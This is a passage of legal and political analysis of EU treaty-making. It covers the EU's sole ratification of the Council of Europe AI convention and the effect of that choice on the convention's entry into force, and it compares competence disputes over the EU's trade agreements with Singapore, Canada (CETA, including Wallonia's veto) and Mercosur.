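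If the EU fails to get the votes "despite its best efforts", the ministers expect the Commission to propose that the EU empower its member states to join the convention alongside it, as Article 2(1) TFEU allows. Article 30 opens the convention to every member of the Council of Europe, so the other parties could not stop the 27 member states from joining.

That gives the EU a strong position in the negotiations. If the other parties refuse to let it cast 27 votes, they would face 27 more parties that vote the same way. Refusing would gain them little except delay, though the delay could be long because each member state would have to ratify through its own national procedure, and many would need a vote in parliament.

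France and the Commission read this fallback differently in August 2024. France called it a two-step approach and said it would closely monitor whether the Commission followed it. If the EU obtained neither the 27 votes nor the member states' accession, France would consider the EU's general interest poorly defended and would examine "all appropriate steps". The Commission promised only to strive for the votes. If that failed, it would "consider other appropriate courses of action", and it insisted that nothing in the decision could interfere with its right to choose what to propose. France's second step, the member states' accession, depends on how the Commission uses that right, because the Council cannot normally adopt such a measure without a Commission proposal.

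By 2025 the two were closer. The European Commission wrote in the explanatory part of its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) that it "will propose" empowering the member states if the EU does not get its 27 votes. This is a statement of intent, not a legal duty, but it is firmer than anything the Commission offered in 2024.

Even with the votes, the EU would still have to settle who decides how to use them. EU law already requires the Council to adopt the EU's position, on a proposal from the Commission, whenever a treaty body is about to adopt acts with legal effects. The ministers went further and asked for a part in forming "any position, whatever its nature". France asked for adequate time to negotiate positions and for the Commission to reflect the Council's position faithfully. With 27 governments to consult before each meeting, the Commission may find it hard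 to respond when another party changes a proposal during the talks.

National security is the most awkward subject. The ministers want the Commission not to discuss it or take any position on it in the conference. The member states have authority over national security, but they are not parties and attend only as part of the EU delegation. If the United Kingdom or Norway raised a question about AI in intelligence work, neither the Commission nor the 27 governments would have a clear right to answer.

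### Where the 20 months went

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 617 days after signing it. The following table divides that time into stages.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares its proposal to conclude | 5 September 2024 to 3 June 2025 | 271 |
| Member states examine the proposal | 3 June to 18 July 2025 | 45 |
| Council requests and Parliament gives consent | 18 July 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 236 |
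| Council adopts the decision | 11 March to 21 April 2026 | 41 |
| EU deposits its ratification | 21 April to 15 May 2026 | 24 |

The Commission's stage took the longest. A new dispute over competence would probably have changed the proposal, but its recitals on votes, national security and future treaties repeat those of the 2024 decision almost word for word. The main additions were two declarations, one on private companies and one on the territory covered. A new Commission took office on 1 December 2024, which may have slowed a file that nobody was treating as urgent. It is unclear why two short declarations took nine months, but nothing links the delay to a dispute between the EU and its member states.

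The member states then moved quickly. Their working party discussed the proposal on 10 June and 8 July 2025. The delegations asked for no changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), a note of 18 July. Portugal did not renew its objection. The note invited the ambassadors to use a written procedure to request the Parliament's consent, "in view of the urgency of the matter".

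The European Parliament took almost eight months to reach its resolution of 11 March 2026. The resolution lists a joint recommendation from the internal market and civil liberties committees and a letter from the culture and education committee. This division of work reflects the question that troubled the ministers in 2022, whether the convention is about markets or rights, but this time the question arose between committees of one institution. The Parliament would have had to consent even if the member states had also joined.

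The European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU's conclusion of the convention. The EU had signed it a year and a half earlier, but Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework* and European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both described the vote as approval of the signature.

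The last two stages together took about two months. The EU ratified in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026), so part of the final wait was probably for a suitable ceremony.

Routine procedure therefore took up almost all of the 20 months. The governments had argued over competence during the few weeks of bargaining in July 2024 and settled the dispute before the EU signed. The Marrakesh Treaty is a rough comparison. The EU took about 20 months to ratify it after the Court had removed all doubt about competence, but in that time the EU also had to pass laws to implement the treaty.

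The EU-only route probably saved time, because no national parliament had to approve the convention. The Istanbul Convention's six years are a poor guide to how much, because many governments opposed what that treaty said. But even an uncontroversial text can wait years for approval in one of 27 parliaments.

### Five ratifications, three from members

The EU's choice also made it harder for the convention to enter into force. Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the organisation.

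The EU has decided that only it should become a party, so 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members cannot supply any of the three ratifications, leaving 19 that can.

By October 2026, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU had signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which are not Council of Europe members, had also signed. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, only the EU had ratified. The convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the 19.

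It is difficult to judge how much earlier the convention might have entered into force if EU states had been free to join. They were well placed to ratify, because the AI Act already gave them most of the law they would need, whereas many of the 19 still have to decide how to implement the convention. Finding three willing governments among the 27 does not seem difficult. The drafters appear to have expected EU states to join, since Article 27 contains a rule for parties that are EU members.

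None of the fifteen signatories outside the EU had ratified, though they faced no such obstacle. Seven of them signed on the first day and had had more than two years to ratify. Low priority and ordinary parliamentary business seem to explain the delay, and both could have slowed EU states too. Under a mixed procedure, the EU's own ratification might also have come later than May 2026. The EU's decision did not by itself keep the convention out of force, but it made a slow process more fragile because the convention now depends on a smaller group of mostly small states.

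The voting arrangement cannot produce the missing ratifications, because the ministers foresee that EU member states might join only if the conference refuses the EU its 27 votes, and the conference will not exist until the convention is in force. Unless the EU changes its decision, all the missing ratifications will have to come from outside the EU.

Some web pages nevertheless describe the convention as already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a news post on the site of the AI auditing company BABL AI, has an update dated August 2025. The update claims that the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and that the United Kingdom, France and Norway were among those that had ratified it. In August 2025 no one had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed.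 France had not signed, and the decision it had helped to shape a year earlier prevented it from joining.

If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The conference would have until the spring of 2028 to agree on its rules of procedure, and Article 23 makes no provision for a failure to agree. The parties could still consult one another without those rules, but each party must also report on how it carries out the convention, and the conference sets the format for the reports under its rules. A long dispute over the EU's 27 votes could therefore delay the reports, which are the convention's only regular check on whether its parties comply.

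## Trade: the EU's agreements with Singapore and Canada

The EU signed the AI convention within ten weeks because its governments agreed that it should join alone. They had not agreed on this when the EU finished negotiating trade deals with Singapore and Canada in the mid-2010s. The two deals were similar. Both cut tariffs, opened markets in services and public contracts, and let foreign investors bring claims against a government before a special tribunal. The European Commission believed that the EU could conclude both without its member states, but almost all the member states disagreed.

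The Commission asked the Court of Justice to rule on the Singapore agreement before seeking signatures. It let the member states become parties to the Canadian agreement in the hope of a quick signature. The Canadian agreement's trade rules took effect two years before Singapore's, but the Singapore trade agreement is now fully in force, while the Canadian one is still not fully in force ten years after its signature.

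### Singapore: the question goes to Court

Negotiators initialled most of the Singapore text on 20 September 2013 and finished the chapter on protecting investors in October 2014. The tariff chapters raised no difficulty because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence. But the agreement also covered investment, transport, competition, intellectual property, and labour and environmental standards. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 had added "foreign direct investment" to trade policy, but the scope of that addition was unclear.

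On 10 July 2015, the Commission asked the Court whether the EU could "sign and conclude alone" the agreement with Singapore, and which provisions fell under exclusive EU competence, shared competence or the competence of the member states alone (request reproduced in EPHA's *Understanding opinion 2/15*, 2017). The European Parliament supported the Commission. The Council and 25 of the then 28 member states argued for a mixed agreement (*Opinion 2/15 of the CJEU*, 2018).

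Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, agreed with the governments on many points. In her opinion of 21 December 2016, she placed parts of transport, as well as labour and environmental standards, under shared competence. The Court's ruling of 16 May 2017 was closer to the Commission's view, but it still did not allow the EU to conclude the agreement alone.

### Opinion 2/15, subject by subject

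For most subjects, the Court asked whether a commitment was essentially intended to promote, facilitate or govern trade with other countries and had direct and immediate effects on it. Commitments that met this test fell under trade policy, where the EU has exclusive competence. The table follows the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion (2017).

| Subject | Competence | Reason |
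|---|---|---|
| Market access for goods and most services, public procurement, renewable energy | Exclusive | Part of trade policy |
| Transport services | Exclusive | Commitments may affect EU transport rules |
| Protection of direct investment | Exclusive | Part of trade policy since 2009 |
| Intellectual property and competition | Exclusive | Part of trade policy |
| Sustainable development | Exclusive | Sets conditions for opening trade |
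| Protection of non-direct investment | Shared | No EU acts for the agreement to affect |
| Disputes between investors and states | Shared | Takes cases away from national courts |
| Transparency and disputes between the parties | Exclusive, except for non-direct investment | Follows the subject it serves |

The EU treaties exclude transport from trade policy, so the Court applied the ERTA rule. The EU already had regulations on sea, rail and road transport, and promises to Singapore might affect them.

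The sustainable development chapter was a harder question because labour and environmental policy are normally shared between the EU and its member states, and most governments wanted them treated that way here. The Court reasoned that the chapter regulated trade, because it made freer trade conditional on each side meeting its existing international obligations to protect workers and the environment. The EU could therefore agree to it alone. If the Court had decided otherwise, almost every modern EU trade agreement would have needed approval in every member state.

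Non-direct investment, also called portfolio investment, means buying shares or other assets without intending to influence how a company is run. A Singaporean fund that buys a few shares in a French manufacturer makes a portfolio investment, while a Singaporean company that buys the manufacturer outright makes a direct one. Of the two, the EU treaties mention only direct investment as part of trade policy.

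The Commission argued that the EU had exclusive competence over portfolio investment under the ERTA doctrine, because the agreement might affect Article 63 TFEU, which already requires free movement of capital between the EU and other countries. The Court rejected this argument because an agreement can affect EU legislation but not the founding treaties, which rank above the agreement. The EU had no such legislation on portfolio investment, so the competence was shared with the member states. The argument for exclusive competence was stronger for the AI convention, because the AI Act supplied the common rules that were missing here.

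An investor could take a dispute with a member state to a tribunal instead of that state's courts, and the state could not refuse. The Commission argued that this was only a procedure for enforcing the investment rules, so it should fall under the same competence as those rules. The Court answered that a system that removes disputes from national courts is more than an enforcement procedure, and that the EU cannot set one up without the member states' consent. This applied even to disputes over direct investment, even though the EU alone can agree on rules to protect such investment. The same question would arise if an AI treaty let companies challenge a national regulator before an international tribunal.

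The Court later made clear in its OTIF ruling that portfolio investment did not by itself require the member states to join, though the tribunals may have required it.

The shared subjects made up a small part of the agreement. They took up much of one of its 17 chapters and the related clauses in five others, according to IPPT's *Free Trade Agreement between the EU and Singapore does not completely fall*, which reproduces the ruling's closing passage.

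### One deal becomes two

The Court had ruled only on the agreement "as it stands". If the negotiators removed the parts that required the member states' participation, the EU could conclude the rest alone. Many observers nevertheless expected national ratification to follow, and IISD's *ECJ rules that European Union–Singapore FTA requires ratification by EU member states* predicted that the agreement would need approval from national and regional parliaments.

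In April 2018, the Commission presented a trade agreement with Singapore that the EU would join alone and a separate investment protection agreement that the EU and its member states would join together.

| Step | Trade agreement | Investment protection agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposals | 18 April 2018 | 18 April 2018 |
| Signature | 19 October 2018 | 19 October 2018 |
| European Parliament's consent | 13 February 2019 | 13 February 2019 |
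| Council concludes for the EU | 8 November 2019 | Awaiting national approvals |
| Entry into force | 21 November 2019 | Awaiting national approvals |

The EU did not divide the two agreements exactly where the Court had drawn its line. It could have put the protection of direct investment in the trade agreement, but investors often hold both direct and other investments, and they would have faced two sets of rules. The EU therefore put all investment protection in the second agreement, together with the tribunals. The trade agreement kept the rules on whether direct investors may enter the market.

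The dispute over competence considerably delayed the EU's agreement with Singapore. The Court took 22 months to give its opinion, and the Commission took another 11 to present the two new texts. The trade agreement entered into force 19 months after that. At that pace, a proposal in July 2015 would have brought the trade rules into force in early 2017 instead of late 2019. This estimate is rough, because the Commission also used the time to replace the original arbitration system with a standing investment tribunal like the one it had agreed with Canada. Still, the Singapore deal faced little organised opposition, so it is nearly as clear a case of delay caused by a competence dispute as the Marrakesh Treaty.

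Later agreements benefited from that delay. In May 2018 the EU's ministers accepted the practice of splitting agreements in two but kept the right to decide case by case. Vietnam signed a similar pair of agreements in June 2019, and its trade agreement entered into force in August 2020. The EU later split its Mercosur deal in a different way. The encyclopedia article *Free trade agreements of the European Union* describes the two-part structure as the new design of EU trade negotiations.

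The investment half needs approval in every member state, and several had still not approved the investment agreement with Singapore in 2025, seven years after its signature. Meanwhile, investors still depend on about a dozen older treaties between Singapore and individual EU countries. Splitting the deal let the trade rules avoid this delay but did not speed up the investment rules.

### Canada: member states as parties, for the sake of speed

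CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada, removes more than 99% of tariffs between the two sides. The Council of the EU's *EU-Canada trade agreement* (2016) traces the talks to a 2009 mandate, which ministers widened in September 2011 to include investment protection. The negotiators finished in 2014, then replaced the original arbitration system with a permanent investment court during a legal review that ended in February 2016.

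On 5 July 2016, while the Singapore case was still before the Court, the Commission proposed that the EU and its member states sign and conclude CETA together. In the proposal, it argued that CETA and the Singapore agreement had essentially the same contents, so the EU's competence had to be the same for both, and it maintained that this competence was exclusive. Because many governments disagreed, it proposed a mixed agreement to avoid delaying the signature, without giving up its position in Court. That November, the Irish government told its parliament that the Commission had chosen a mixed agreement because of the position of Ireland and other member states (Oireachtas, 2016).

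Waiting for the Court would have delayed the signature until at least mid-2017, so the Commission's choice was reasonable at the time. The ruling later showed that the governments had been right at least about the tribunals, which CETA also had. But a mixed agreement gave every government a say over the whole text, including the tariffs, and some used that power for other purposes. Romania and Bulgaria withheld their support until Canada promised to drop visa requirements for their citizens. Slovenia's objections concerned water, food standards and the investment court, according to The Slovenia Times' *Govt nods to CETA, adds parliament will have final say*.

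### How a region could block the signature

CETA covered both federal and regional subjects, so under Article 167 of Belgium's constitution it needed both federal and regional approval. Under a 1994 agreement among Belgium's governments, the foreign minister cannot sign such a treaty until each government concerned has authorised it. The federal government cannot overrule a refusal.

In April 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south of Belgium, asked the regional government to withhold its authorisation. It repeated the request on 14 October by 46 votes to 16. The Brussels region and the French-speaking community also withheld authorisation. The EU and Canada had planned to sign at a summit on 27 October, but on 24 October Belgium's prime minister, Charles Michel, told the EU that his country could not sign.

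Belgium's governments reached a settlement on the day of the planned summit. The Walloon parliament approved it the next day by 58 votes to 5, and the Council adopted its decisions on CETA that evening. The EU, its member states and Canada signed on 30 October, three days late.

### What Wallonia obtained

Canada and the EU did not change CETA's text. Wallonia obtained a series of commitments about how they would interpret it and what Belgium would do next. Most of these are in a declaration by Belgium, which the Council recorded in its minutes:

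- Belgium would ask the Court of Justice whether the investment court was compatible with EU law.
- Wallonia, Brussels and three other regional or community governments did not intend to ratify CETA with the investment court as it stood at signature, unless their parliaments decided otherwise.
- If any of Belgium's parliaments definitively refused, the federal government would notify the Council within a year that Belgium could not ratify.
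- Belgium reserved the right to use safeguards if imports disrupted its farm markets.

Canada and the EU also adopted a joint interpretative instrument, which is binding on specific points. Work on it had begun before Wallonia's refusal, and the Walloon government pressed for stronger wording. One passage confirms that governments may take privatised services back into public hands. The Council of Canadians, a campaign group, had warned that the investment court would let companies challenge such decisions.

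Wallonia was only partly responsible for keeping the investment court out of CETA's provisional application, since Germany had already pressed for this. On 13 October 2016 the German Constitutional Court refused to block the agreement's signature, on the understanding that provisional application would cover only matters undoubtedly within EU competence.

### Was Wallonia right to hold out?

Paul Magnette, who led the Walloon government, defended the refusal on democratic grounds. Belgium's constitution gives regional parliaments a say over treaties that touch their powers, and that say would mean little if they could not refuse. The EU had negotiated CETA largely in confidence. By Magnette's account, Walloon politicians had raised their objections a year earlier, but the Commission engaged seriously with them only in the final weeks, when refusal was the one means of pressure left. The objections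 also concerned a matter that needed the regions' approval. Seven months later, the Court held that the EU could not create investor tribunals without the member states' consent, which in Belgium requires the approval of the regions.

The argument against Wallonia's veto is that the region has about 3.6 million people, under 1% of the EU's population at the time. All the other member states, Belgium's federal government and Flanders, which has more people than Wallonia, were ready to sign. The directly elected European Parliament still had to vote on the deal. The veto also covered tariffs and customs rules, over which neither Wallonia nor Belgium has any power of its own. Such a veto leaves a country negotiating with the EU unsure until the last moment whether an agreed text will be signed. Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks in Wallonia on 21 October, saying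 that the EU seemed incapable of reaching an agreement.

Much of this conflict came from putting trade and investment into one agreement. Wallonia had a good claim to be heard on the investment court but a poor one to block lower tariffs, and one signature covered both. The EU later put the two subjects into separate agreements with Singapore. If CETA had been split the same way in 2016, Wallonia could have held out over the investment court indefinitely while the trade agreement went ahead. The region would also have had less influence, and its supporters could fairly say that the Commission listened only because the whole deal was at risk.

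### Opinion 1/17

As promised, Belgium asked the Court on 7 September 2017 whether the investment court system respected the Court's own authority over EU law, the principle of equal treatment and the right to an independent and accessible court.

On 30 April 2019 the Court found the system compatible with the EU treaties. It reasoned that CETA's tribunals may interpret only CETA itself and must treat EU and national law as facts, following the interpretation of the EU's own courts. They may award compensation but cannot strike down a law. The Court also read the agreement as preventing tribunals from questioning the level of public protection a legislature has chosen, for example on health or food safety. On access for smaller companies, it relied partly on a commitment that Wallonia's resistance had helped to secure from the Commission during the crisis of October 2016.

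The case lasted almost 20 months but did not delay the trade rules, which took effect two weeks after Belgium's request. Belgium has still not ratified CETA, more than seven years after the Court gave the answer Belgium wanted.

### In force provisionally since 2017

The European Parliament consented to CETA on 15 February 2017. Provisional application began on 21 September, according to the Slovak Ministry of Economy. It covers provisions within exclusive EU competence. The two sides had aimed for 1 July, but a disagreement over Canada's cheese quotas delayed the start.

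Most of the agreement has operated since then. HillNotes (2025), a publication of Canada's Library of Parliament, lists the exceptions as parts of the investment, financial services and intellectual property chapters, including investor protection and the investment court. The intellectual property exception is a single article on criminal penalties for filming in cinemas. The Council set these limits before the Court issued Opinion 2/15 in 2017, and they came close to the line the Court drew in that opinion.

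CETA needs every member state's approval to enter fully into force. The ratification record comes from *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, as of July 2026.

| Year | Current member states that ratified |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Malta, Spain |
| 2018 | Lithuania, Portugal, Sweden |
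| 2019 | Austria, Finland, Slovakia |
| 2020 | Luxembourg, Romania |
| 2022 | Netherlands |
| 2023 | Germany |
| Not yet | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia |

Seventeen of the 27 EU member states had ratified CETA by 21 September 2026, when Euronews' *What is CETA* (2026) counted ten that had not. The total may have reached 18 by 5 November, because The Canadian Press' *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026) listed only nine countries that had not ratified and left out Slovenia. The United Kingdom also ratified it, in 2018, before leaving the EU.

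Opinion 1/17 did not speed up ratification. Of the 17 member states that have ratified, eleven did so before the Court ruled and only six in the seven years that followed. This suggests that legal doubt about the investment court was not the main obstacle, although the countries with the fewest objections probably ratified first.

Some of the remaining obstacles are legal. In November 2022 Ireland's Supreme Court held that the constitution did not allow ratification as the law stood, because Irish courts would have had to enforce the tribunals' awards almost automatically. The majority thought parliament could solve this by amending arbitration law. Elsewhere the objections are mostly political. Canada's ambassador to the EU, Jonathan Wilkinson, told a Senate committee that the investment court was the main sticking point, but he also mentioned French farmers' fear of Canadian imports and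 Greek concern over the labelling of feta.

A parliament's vote against ratifying CETA does not necessarily end the agreement's provisional application. Cyprus's parliament rejected CETA in 2020 and the French Senate did so in March 2024, but neither government notified the EU that ratification had failed. The Council had declared in 2016 that provisional application would end if a government gave formal notice that ratification had permanently failed. Professor Jan Wouters told the same committee that such notice from one member state could void the whole agreement, while Wilkinson thought this highly unlikely. Governments that dislike the investment court can therefore leave CETA unratified and keep the trade benefits, since a formal refusal would hurt their own exporters as well as everyone else's.

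Investors bear much of the burden. Crina Viju-Miljusevic of Carleton University told the senators that investors have to rely on whatever arrangements Canada has with each country, which matters most for large, slow projects such as critical mineral mines.

EU institutions have little power to make the remaining countries ratify CETA faster. On 11 March 2026, the day it consented to the AI convention, the European Parliament voted 482 to 108, with 42 abstentions, to urge faster ratification (MLex, *EU's Canada trade agreement needs swift ratification, lawmakers urge*, 2026). An earlier draft of the joint statement issued at the Montreal summit on 30 October 2026, ten years to the day after CETA was signed, stressed the importance of ratifying the agreement. Wilkinson said that Brussels had the line changed because member states, including some that had already ratified, objected that it was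 not the Commission's role to tell them what to do. The final version promised to respect "the ratification processes underway in member states".

Wilkinson expected at least four or five more ratifications within a year, and Hungary's may be the first. Viktor Orbán's government had left CETA unratified, and after his electoral defeat the new government tabled a bill to approve it, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (30 November 2026).

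## Trade: the EU–Mercosur agreement, split in two

The European Commission learned from the Court's opinion on the Singapore agreement which trade rules the EU could agree to without its member states. It applied that lesson to a much larger deal with the South American bloc Mercosur, whose members Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay had been negotiating with the EU for more than 25 years. Governments had planned a single treaty that every member state would ratify, but in 2025 the Commission presented two and put the trade rules in one that the EU could join alone. Those rules took effect provisionally on 1 May 2026, although five governments had voted against the deal and the European Parliament had not yet consented to it. The Parliament had asked the Court of Justice in January to review the deal, and Poland brought a separate case in May.

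### One association agreement becomes two treaties

On 13 September 1999, the Council authorised negotiations towards an association agreement, a treaty that creates a lasting institutional link with another country or region. The Council must approve association agreements unanimously. This one would also have covered areas where the EU and its member states share competence, so every member state would have had to ratify it.

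In May 2018 the ministers confirmed the plan, stating that the association agreements then under negotiation with Mexico, Mercosur and Chile "will remain mixed agreements". They also reserved the right to decide whether to split any trade agreement. The passage appears in the European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), the resolution that took the deal to the Court.

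Negotiators agreed on the trade part in June 2019 and on the political part a year later. They then reopened the talks to add commitments on deforestation and finished in Montevideo on 6 December 2024. On 3 September 2025 the European Commission presented the result as two agreements, a partnership agreement for the EU and its member states and an interim trade agreement for the EU alone.

The EU split its deal with Singapore by subject, with trade in one treaty and investment protection in another. The Mercosur partnership agreement covers everything, including trade, and a separate interim agreement repeats the trade part. The interim agreement lapses only when the partnership agreement enters into force, so the trade rules can continue even if one national parliament never ratifies the partnership agreement.

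The Commission also changed the voting rule for the partnership agreement. It based its proposal on the TFEU's articles on trade, transport, development and cooperation with other countries, and left out Article 217, which covers association agreements. It reasoned that these subjects were the agreement's main components, so a qualified majority in the Council was enough. The Parliament still wrote in January 2026 that the partnership agreement needed unanimity, although the Council had already adopted the Commission's legal bases in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/185* (2026).

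| | Association agreement, as planned in 1999 | Partnership agreement | Interim trade agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Politics, cooperation and trade | Politics, cooperation and trade | Trade and investment liberalisation |
| Vote in the Council | Unanimity | Qualified majority | Qualified majority |
| European Parliament | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| National ratification | Every member state | Every member state | None |

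Splitting the deal was enough to exempt the trade rules from both the unanimity rule and ratification by national parliaments. Leaving out Article 217 also let a majority of governments sign the partnership agreement, but any member state can still stop that treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, explains the split as a response to years of blocked national ratifications. Campaigners had expected it. *The European Commissionʼs possible attempts to fast track the EU-Mercosur trade deal*, from the German group PowerShift, called splitting an attack on democracy because it would take away member states' vetoes and their parliaments' votes.

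### The vote of 9 January 2026

Commission President von der Leyen had hoped to sign the agreement in mid-December 2025. She had to postpone because the text lacked a qualified majority, according to Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement*. She then offered changes to the farm budget and farming rules to win over Italy. The delay of about a month was ordinary politics, since governments were arguing about beef and farm incomes, not about who had the authority to make the treaty.

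Governments voted by email on 9 January. Romano reports in *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven* that the 21 in favour represented 68.8% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained. Italy has about 13% of the EU's population, so the deal would have failed without its support.

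If the decision had required unanimity, any one of the five opponents could have blocked the deal. One Belgian region had held up the agreement with Canada in 2016, but Belgium could not stop this one by withholding its support.

The European Commission had proposed only signing the interim agreement. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing and provisional application of the Interim Agreement* (2025) added an article under which the trade rules "shall be applied on a provisional basis" with any Mercosur state that completed its own procedures. The rules would apply from the first day of the second month after that state notified the EU.

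The ministers also chose to apply most of the partnership agreement's political chapters provisionally, leaving out subjects such as consular protection and taxation. They added a recital stating that, by signing, the EU was not exercising any shared competence it had not already exercised internally.

### Parliament goes to Court

The two sides signed both treaties in Asunción, Paraguay, on 17 January, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court*, though ASIL gives the date as 16 January. On 21 January the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the treaties and the procedure for concluding them were compatible with EU law.

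An unusual majority backed the request. The Greens and the Left led the initiative, the far-right Patriots for Europe supported it, and the liberals split, with their French and Belgian members in favour. Elcano cautions against reading the result as a forecast of the final vote, because some members wanted legal certainty and did not oppose the deal. But the groups that pushed hardest for the request did oppose it. A favourable vote on consent had looked possible in February or March, and the request put that vote on hold until the Court answers.

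### The arguments about the split

Parliament mainly argues that the Commission may have broken Article 218's rules on negotiating mandates, and the EU institutions' duty to cooperate sincerely, by presenting a separate trade agreement. The Council had authorised an association agreement and repeated in 2018 that it would be mixed. Departing from that mandate also changed how the Council voted and left national parliaments without a vote on the trade rules, although several had already adopted resolutions against the deal. Academics from the Belgian university UCLouvain asked in EUobserver whether the Commission could split the agreement after the Council had twice told it to negotiate a treaty that needed unanimity.

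In response, the Commission cites Opinion 2/15, the Court's ruling on the Singapore agreement, and argues that everything in the interim agreement falls within exclusive EU competence. If that is right, the member states cannot join it.

Gesa Kübek develops this defence in *Has the European Parliament Shot Itself in the Foot?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She argues that a treaty's content decides whether it is EU-only or mixed, and that nobody can know the content until the negotiations end, so the kind of treaty the Council had in mind in 1999 does not matter. She also cites a case about linking the EU's carbon market with Australia's, in which the Court held that the Council could not make its detailed negotiating positions binding on the Commission. She adds that the Council chose to sign the two treaties when it could have refused.

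The Australian case does not quite settle the matter, because it concerned positions that the Council set during negotiations, whereas Parliament complains about the type of treaty that the Council authorised at the start. Kübek also mentions an old argument that signing a treaty cures any irregularity in negotiating it, but the Council made that argument as a party to a case, so it has less weight than a ruling.

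A majority of governments can probably approve the interim agreement, even though it departs from a plan that would have needed the approval of all of them. The voting rule depends on what a treaty contains, and trade agreements like this one need only a qualified majority.

The partnership agreement is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it sets up a joint council, a joint committee and a broad political relationship, much as an association agreement does. If the Court decided that Article 217 should have applied, the five votes against would have been enough to defeat the partnership agreement. The interim agreement has its own legal basis and would not necessarily be affected.

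Apart from the question of competence, Parliament also objected to the treaties' rebalancing mechanism, which lets either side seek compensation when the other's laws badly damage its trade benefits, even if those laws do not break the agreement. Parliament fears that Mercosur countries could use the mechanism to discourage new EU rules on pesticides or deforestation. Brazil interprets it as covering measures dating back to 2019, which the Commission disputes.

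Kübek replies that an arbitration panel cannot order the EU to change its laws, and can make non-binding suggestions about compensation only if both sides agree. She adds that the Court accepted broader tribunal powers in its 2019 opinion on the EU's agreement with Canada. The Court could still approve the split but object to this mechanism, and the parties would then have to renegotiate for a reason unrelated to who may make the treaty.

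### Applying the treaty before Parliament's vote

Argentina and Uruguay completed their ratifications on 26 February 2026, and von der Leyen announced provisional application the next day, according to White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion*. Brazil and Paraguay followed. The Council of the EU's *Notice concerning the provisional application of the Interim Agreement on Trade* (2026) set 1 May as the starting date for all four countries.

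Article 218 lets the Council apply a treaty provisionally without asking Parliament. But since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 strengthened Parliament's role in trade, the EU has usually waited for Parliament's consent first, as it did with Canada. Julian Schramm's *From Capacity to Necessity* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) names the 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom as an exception. Parliament has regretted earlier decisions to apply agreements provisionally without its consent, according to its research service's website (European Parliament, 2026).

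Opponents objected before the Council's decision took effect. On the day of the vote, Greens/EFA argued in *Governments push through agreement in defiance of farmers and the European Parliament* (2026) that applying the deal early broke both a framework agreement between the EU institutions and the duty of sincere cooperation. More than 170 civil society and farmers' groups asked the EU to wait, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU-Mercosur* (2026). According to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces provisional application of EU-Mercosur agreement*, Commission spokesperson Olof Gill answered that the procedure followed the EU treaties, and Bernd Lange, who chairs Parliament's trade committee, welcomed the decision.

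Schramm and Kübek both defend the Commission by arguing that the Council's wording, "shall be applied", left it little or no choice. This argument shifts responsibility to the Council, which had added that wording before Parliament had voted on anything. Schramm also argues, on political grounds, that the EU had to show its trading partners that it could keep its commitments at a time when the United States was raising trade barriers.

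Kübek argues that the split gives Parliament more power, because the interim agreement needs Parliament's consent in its own right. If the EU had instead provisionally applied the trade part of a single mixed treaty, Parliament would have had no separate vote on that part during the years of national ratification. The trade rules took effect before Parliament could vote on them, which reduces this advantage, but a definitive refusal would still end their provisional application.

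Parliament's request for an opinion has postponed its vote on consent. If members had voted in the spring, they could have stopped the trade rules at about the time the rules took effect. They will now vote after companies have traded under the rules for a year and a half or more.

### Poland's case

On 10 May 2026, nine days after the trade rules took effect, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's decision on signing and provisionally applying the interim agreement (Case C-460/26, Poland v Council). Poland alleged a breach of the EU treaties, an abuse of powers and a failure to cooperate sincerely. It also asked the Court to suspend the decision until the final judgment, arguing that cheaper food produced with chemicals banned in the EU would harm health, the environment and farmers' incomes.

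The Court's Vice-President refused the suspension on 29 September. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026) explains that a judge may suspend a decision only if the applicant has an arguable case, the suspension is urgent, and the balance of interests favours it. A suspension is urgent if serious and irreparable damage would otherwise occur before the judgment. The Vice-President found that Poland had not shown this and did not consider the other two conditions.

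On the facts, the order goes against Poland. Mercosur farm products could already enter the EU before the agreement and must still meet EU food safety rules. Poland gave no specific figures showing that farms would have to close, and the Commission can restrict imports if they surge.

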